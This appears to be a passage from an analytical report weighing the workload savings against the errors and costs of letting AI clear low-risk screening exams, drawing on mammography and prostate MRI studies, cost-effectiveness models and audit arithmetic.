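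Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose radiologists find 80% of the cancers in an ordinary queue, and a trial compares separate groups of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise or fall of about ten percentage points, it would need roughly 200 to 300 cancers in each group. At Córdoba's rates, that means about 10,000 to 14,000 deferred exams per group, from 25,000 to 40,000 women. Fewer exams would be needed if both sets of radiologists read the same ones. A difference in false alarms would show up much sooner, because almost all of the women are healthy.

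Wildlife projects could answer this question for their own volunteers with far less effort. A project could take deferred photographs that experts have already labelled and show volunteers some of them in a queue of only deferred photographs and the rest mixed in with ordinary ones. If volunteers get about 60% right, some 1,500 answers from each queue would be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. At ten seconds a photograph, those 3,000 answers would take a little over eight hours of volunteers' time.

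## Whether the saved work is worth the errors and costs

Even if the AI is right when it is confident and people do well on the rest, deferral benefits a service only if the saved work is worth more than the added errors and costs. Studies usually report the saving as a percentage of "workload", but researchers use that word for several different things. The most common measure, the number of readings, tends to make the saving look largest.

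### What a saved reading is worth

A reading is one person looking at one case. Some readings take much longer than others, and confident software takes over the quick ones. If it clears 60% of exams, the share of reading time saved is

0.6 × c ÷ (0.6 × c + 0.4 × r)

where c is the average time for a cleared exam and r the average for the rest. The saving is 60% only if the two times are equal. With the average times from the German study PRAIM, 39 and 67 seconds, the saving is 47%. If the remaining exams took three times as long as the cleared ones, it would be 33%.

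The gap between the drop in readings and the drop in reading time can be even wider when the type of image also changes. In the Córdoba simulation, replacing double-read ordinary mammograms with AI-sorted tomosynthesis cut the number of readings by 72%, from 31,974 to 8,830, but cut reading time by only 30%, according to AuntMinnie.

News reports can present a fall in the number of readings as a fall in reading time. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a British study in which the number of readings fell by 32.1%, from 288,616 to 195,983, but calls this a 32.1% reduction in time spent reading.

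Reading is also only part of the work. Doubtful exams go to a third reader or a consensus meeting, and women who are recalled need further tests. The PRAIM researchers estimated what would happen to each stage if nobody read the exams their software tagged normal:

| What is counted | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Readings | 57% |
| Reading time | 43% |
| Exams sent to a consensus meeting | 19% |
| Women recalled | 15% |

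(The reduction in reading time follows from the averages above.)

Combining these into a single figure requires knowing how long each stage takes. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, worked this out for Norway's national programme, which screened about 247,000 women in 2024. They allowed one minute for a reading, five minutes for a consensus discussion among two or three radiologists, and an hour for assessing a recalled woman. On these assumptions, reading took 6.5 person-years, consensus 2.9 and assessment 6.2. The total is about 22% of the work of the country's breast radiologists, who spend most of their time on other patients.

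Applying the German reductions to the Norwegian hours suggests that leaving 57% of readings undone would save roughly 4.3 person-years, which is just over a quarter of the radiologists' screening work and 6% of all their work. That is still worth having where radiologists are scarce, but it would not end a shortage.

Small changes later in the process can cancel the saving. Hovda and colleagues considered using AI as one of the two readers, which would save 3.3 person-years. Doubling the number of consensus discussions would use up 2.9 of those. Raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of work, more than the whole saving, and by their figures the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%. In Córdoba, where the AI strategy also raised recalls, the roughly 220 extra assessments would use up a third of the 664 hours saved on reading, if reading and assessment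 each took as long as in Norway.

Hovda and colleagues deliberately rounded their times up. They counted a minute for each reading, but the average was 41 seconds, so the saving on reading may be smaller than they calculated. They also assumed five minutes for consensus, which was longer than the measured time, so extra discussions may add less time than they calculated.

### One program used in several ways

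Comparing studies is difficult because they use different software on different women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 17 ways of using one program, Mia, on the same 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. In this study, called GEMINI, two people read every exam as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they did not recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers re-read her exam with the AI's marks visible. Of the 17 arrangements, only this extra check was used live. The researchers simulated the others from the recorded results.

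Ordinary double reading found 106 cancers and recalled 4.5% of the women. The changes below are relative to those results.

| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Recall rate | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after double reading (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra check with a stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
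| Replaces the second reader only when both say "normal" | 0% | −12.2% | −37% |
| The same, plus the live extra check (main strategy) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The main strategy works because its two parts offset each other. Skipping the second reading when the first reader and the AI both consider an exam normal removes the second reader's false alarms as well as the work. The extra check then uses some of that saving to find more cancers. Three variants with other thresholds found 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers, with 2.9% to 5.6% fewer recalls and 33% to 36% fewer readings.

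A service can also use these figures to estimate how much extra work it takes to find the last few cancers. With the stricter threshold, the extra check would have required 896 reviews and 45 recalls to find 10 cancers. The looser threshold, which was used live, required 1,345 reviews and 55 recalls to find 11. The eleventh cancer therefore took 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls, compared with an average of about 90 reviews and four or five recalls for each of the first ten.

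The 31% saving assumes that one person does each extra review. It falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, so a service that kept the live arrangement would save about a fifth to a quarter of its readings. Counting readings somewhat understates the AI's benefit, because 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds, but only senior staff did them. The program also could not read 10.4% of the exams sent to it. If those women had ordinary double reading, the 31% saving would shrink to about 28%.

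Every arrangement in GEMINI keeps at least one human reader on each exam. The study therefore shows what a programme might lose by dropping the second reader from some exams, but not what it would lose by leaving exams with no human reader, which is the step that supporters and critics of clearing disagree about.

### Clearing, second reading and assistance

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about 1.03 million exams and sorted them by how each used AI. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no change from conventional reading, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

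| Use of AI | Cancers found | Recalls | First-round readings | Exams needing arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing or sorting by risk (5 studies) | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 63% fewer | Unchanged or 28% fewer, where reported |
| Replacing one of two readers (6 studies) | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23% to 50% fewer | From 21% fewer to 305% more |
| Assistance (2 studies) | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change | No change, where reported |

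Replacing one of two readers with AI reliably reduces first-round readings, but the AI and the remaining reader may disagree so often that the work moves to arbitration. Using AI to assist readers may help them find more cancers, though two studies are too few to be sure, and it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

Sossavi and colleagues conclude that the first approach consistently halves the workload without compromising detection, but their data support a weaker claim. One of their five studies cleared only 19% of exams. In another, the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every exam, so the 41 extra cancers it found are not evidence for leaving exams unread. The other four studies simulated clearing on old records. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, detection rose because a safety net also flagged suspicious exams. In the other three, the approach found 1,072 cancers, 1.7% fewer than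 the 1,091 found by conventional reading.

Recalls fell in all four simulations, but a simulation cannot show how radiologists react to the AI. Sossavi and colleagues searched for studies published up to January 2024, so they did not include the Córdoba trial, where recalls rose.

### A poor trade in prostate scans

Using AI to clear patients works much less well where few of them are healthy. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) used 1,612 MRI examinations of men with suspected prostate cancer from two Dutch hospitals and one Norwegian hospital. About a quarter of the examinations were of men who had clinically significant cancer. Fifteen versions of a network scored each scan. The AI decided the case if the scores were close together; otherwise, a radiologist's original reading stood.

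The researchers allowed no loss of sensitivity, since a missed cancer could go untreated. They asked how many scans the AI could decide if specificity were allowed to fall by up to 0.05 or 0.10. With the 0.10 limit, the AI could decide 20% of scans at the first hospital and 10% at the second, but it brought no significant gain at the third. With the 0.05 limit, it brought no significant gain at any hospital.

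At the first hospital, radiologists would read about 138 fewer scans, or 20% of the total. If specificity fell from 58% to 48%, there would be up to 51 more false alarms among the 514 examinations without serious cancer. At the second hospital, saving 72 readings could bring up to 54 more false alarms. These men would face an unpleasant biopsy they did not need, which would also take up staff time. Saving between one and three readings for each unnecessary biopsy is a poor exchange unless radiologists are extremely scarce.

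Fransen and colleagues point out that their test favoured the radiologists. Men whose scans looked normal to a radiologist did not have a biopsy, so the study counted them as healthy. The third hospital also supplied only 200 examinations, too few to rule out a modest benefit. But better data would not remove the main obstacle, which is that the AI was taking over diagnoses as well as all-clears. Most of the scans it was sure about at the first hospital were ones that a radiologist had found at least doubtful.

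### Why cost studies reach different rankings

Economists try to weigh saved work against errors by expressing both in money. Mehmet Eren Ahsen and colleagues did this for American mammography in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making in screening mammography* (2025). They compared radiologists reading every exam, AI reading every exam, and delegation, in which the AI handles low-risk exams and passes the rest to radiologists. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Ahsen works, the costs they counted included setting up the software, radiologists' time, follow-up tests and possible lawsuits. Delegation cost the least, saving up to 30.1%.

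Delegation does best when cancer is rare or moderately common. Relying more on radiologists may be better where cancer is common, and relying more on AI may be better where radiologists are very scarce. If courts hold AI to a stricter standard than doctors, hospitals may avoid automation even when it would otherwise save money. The results rest on a programming contest held in 2016–17. Today's software is much better, which should help both strategies that use AI and might change which of them ranks higher.

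*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026), a British modelling study, used accuracy figures from ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study of AI as a reader. Compared with double reading, AI alone saved the most, at £160 over the lifetime of each woman invited. One reader with AI saved £31, and two readers with AI cost £73 more. The study did not model having AI clear some exams and defer others, so its ranking does not directly contradict the American one.

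Their result depends mostly on the cost of a reading. They put the staff cost of each reading at £25.11 and the whole cost of the AI at £5.91 per exam. They could not say whether AI alone would improve health, because their estimate ran from a loss of 77 years of healthy life per 100,000 women to a gain of 94. But they valued each of those years at £20,000, so even the largest loss would be worth only about £15 a woman, far less than the £160 saved.

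The price of £25.11 a reading is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian timings. A radiologist on the salary Hill and Roadevin use, working the hours Hovda and colleagues assume, costs about £1.50 a minute. The £25.11 is about 17 times that, although it also allows for arbitration and temporary staff. If a reading cost £1.50, the AI would cost nearly four times as much as the reading it replaced. Hill and Roadevin found that their ranking did not change when they doubled the AI's cost, but that is a much smaller change.

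This may explain why *An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2025) was less favourable. It found that AI was unlikely to be good value at €3 per exam, even when AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every exam. At €1, AI cost about the same as current practice. It became clearly worthwhile if it reduced interval cancers by 5%, but MASAI, the best trial so far, did not settle whether AI achieves that reduction.

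*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* gives the most direct estimate of the value of having a radiologist read every exam. In the model, using one radiologist and AI on every exam saved €8,439 in screening costs and added 8.8 years of healthy life compared with double reading. When AI alone cleared the low-risk exams and one radiologist read the rest, the saving rose to €29,376 but the gain fell to 5.2 years. This was still better than double reading on both measures, but compared with keeping one radiologist on every exam, it saved only about €5,800 for each year of healthy life lost. A health service that pays £20,000 to gain such a year should reject that trade, unless the radiologists' time is worth much more elsewhere than their salaries.

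False alarms can also change which option is the best value. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, specificity affected the results most. AI assistance was the best value for a health service willing to pay up to about S$30,000 for a year of healthy life. AI alone found more cancers but recalled more women, and became attractive only above S$35,000–40,000. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* describes an earlier study of diabetic eye screening, also in Singapore, in which the yearly cost per patient was $77 with human graders, $66 with AI alone and $62 when AI passed suspected disease to people. Adding human graders to the AI saved more than it cost because they removed some of its false alarms.

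### The same 99% for a deer and for a cancer

How much confidence is enough depends on these costs, as the following example with invented costs shows. Suppose software labels 100,000 wildlife survey photographs "deer" and 100,000 screening mammograms "normal", all with 99% confidence. The scores are well calibrated, so 1,000 labels in each set are wrong, and people would correct every error if they checked.

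| | Deer photograph | Mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a human check | 5p | £10 for two readings |
| Cost of an error | £1 | £20,000 |
| Average loss if nobody checks | 1p | £200 |
| Cost of checking all 100,000 | £5,000 | £1 million |
| Cost of errors if nobody checks | £1,000 | £20 million |
| Highest error rate worth accepting | 5% | 0.05%, or one in 2,000 |

Under Chow's rule, the software should make the decision if the average loss from its errors is smaller than the cost of a check. The ecologist should therefore accept the labels, but the screening programme should not. Even a 99% chance of having no cancer would mean a woman was at slightly higher risk than average in Córdoba, where more than 99% of all the women screened had no known cancer.

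For the ecologist, the saved work would no longer be worth the errors if each error did more than £5 of damage. It might do that much if some of the "deer" were the only records of a rare antelope.

Córdoba's rate of one known cancer in 1,800 cleared exams is close to the break-even rate. At these prices, the average loss per cleared exam is about £11, slightly more than the £10 saved. The saving would rise to £50 at Hill and Roadevin's price for a reading, making clearing exams clearly worthwhile, but would fall to £3 if each reading were priced at a minute of a radiologist's salary, making it a mistake. People who agree on every count from the trial can therefore still disagree about whether to adopt the scheme.

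Reading an exam can also cause a false alarm, which the table leaves out. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose exams the AI had tagged normal, and nearly all the recalled women were healthy. If a recall costs £200, avoiding these recalls saves about £2.50 per cleared exam, which is enough to change the Córdoba result in favour of clearing.

### Costs outside the reading room

Setting a threshold takes work at each site, and that work often has to be repeated. In Fransen and colleagues' first experiment, the best cut-off for disagreement among the networks was 0.094 at one hospital and 0.037 at another. In GEMINI, the manufacturer recommended recalibrating the program before the study began, but the hospital lacked the time and approvals. It used thresholds from its own older records instead, and the AI flagged 14.6% of exams, up from 13.0% in those records. The hospital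 also postponed updates to its mammography machines because earlier work had shown that such updates could change the AI's performance. In the British study that HospiMedica describes, the AI still had a higher recall rate after the researchers adjusted for current cases.

Ordinary computer faults can also reduce the saving. An old coding error in GEMINI ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never reached the AI. Those women had two human readers anyway, but a programme that had already cut its staff to match the expected saving would have had to find readers for them.

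Hill and Roadevin allow £2.02 per exam for the software licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff oversight, so running the AI costs nearly twice as much as licensing it. Hovda and colleagues add that radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff, who are often in short supply, have to do the testing and quality checks.

Monitoring is hardest for small centres. To have a good chance of finding even one error at Córdoba's error rate, a random audit would need to cover about 5,400 cleared exams, which would take 90 hours at a minute each. Clearing 60% of exams would save an average Norwegian centre about 310 hours of reading a year, so a yearly audit would take nearly a third of the time saved. The smallest centre would save about 110 hours and clear only about 3,400 exams, too few to complete such an audit in a year. Centres with the same machines and software could pool their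 audits if they still looked at each centre's results separately.

The cost of liability is harder to estimate, partly because the law is unsettled. Fransen and colleagues read Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as ruling out autonomous AI in high-risk settings such as medicine, with few exemptions. Hovda and colleagues also think the act requires people to oversee medical decisions, but they note that nobody has yet defined "overseen" and that a later definition might permit AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. Until the term is defined, a hospital that lets AI clear exams no person has read takes a legal risk of unknown size. In the worked example, if compensation doubled the cost of a missed cancer, the highest acceptable error rate would halve, to one in 4,000.

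Radiologists may also lose practice on ordinary cases. In Norway, the 95 radiologists who read screening exams made about 5,200 readings each in 2024. If AI cleared 60% of exams, each would make about 2,100, and few of those would be the plainly normal exams that help readers learn to judge doubtful ones. In GEMINI, senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's extra alerts, usually because nothing had changed since the woman's last mammogram or because they recognised a harmless feature. Trainees need to see many normal exams before they can make these judgements.

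How much skill radiologists would lose is unknown, but a programme can limit the loss with little extra work. A good audit already requires mixing a random sample of low-risk exams into the ordinary queue, and reading these gives radiologists practice on normal cases. Trainees could also read stored exams with known outcomes, although this would use up some of the time saved.

### What a decisive trial would report

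Sossavi and colleagues want studies to report sensitivity, recalls and the number of human readings side by side. That would be an improvement, but staff hours should replace the number of readings. A trial should record the time all staff spend on reading, consensus, further tests, audits and computer faults. It should report senior and junior staff separately, because saving an hour for one group may add an hour of work for the other. It should also count the people the software cannot handle, so that the saving applies to everyone who attends.

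The same trial has to measure harm over the same period: interval cancers, false alarms, unnecessary biopsies and treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble. GEMINI's researchers have not yet counted interval cancers, and a cost model can only estimate them. If the trial measured radiologists' hours and harms for the same women, economists could publish the result at several prices for a radiologist's time, and each health service could look up the result for the price it pays. The trial would need three randomised groups: two readers on every exam, one reader plus AI on every exam, and AI clearing some exams and deferring the rest to radiologists. Without the third group, the trial could not show whether it is worth keeping one reader on every exam.

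The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a study that will test Transpara, the program used in Córdoba, in the national screening programme. The institute mentions reducing the number of exams that two radiologists review, so that only one would review the rest. The screening programme's database already records how long each reading takes at 15 of its 16 centres, so the researchers could report the saving in hours as well as in readings.
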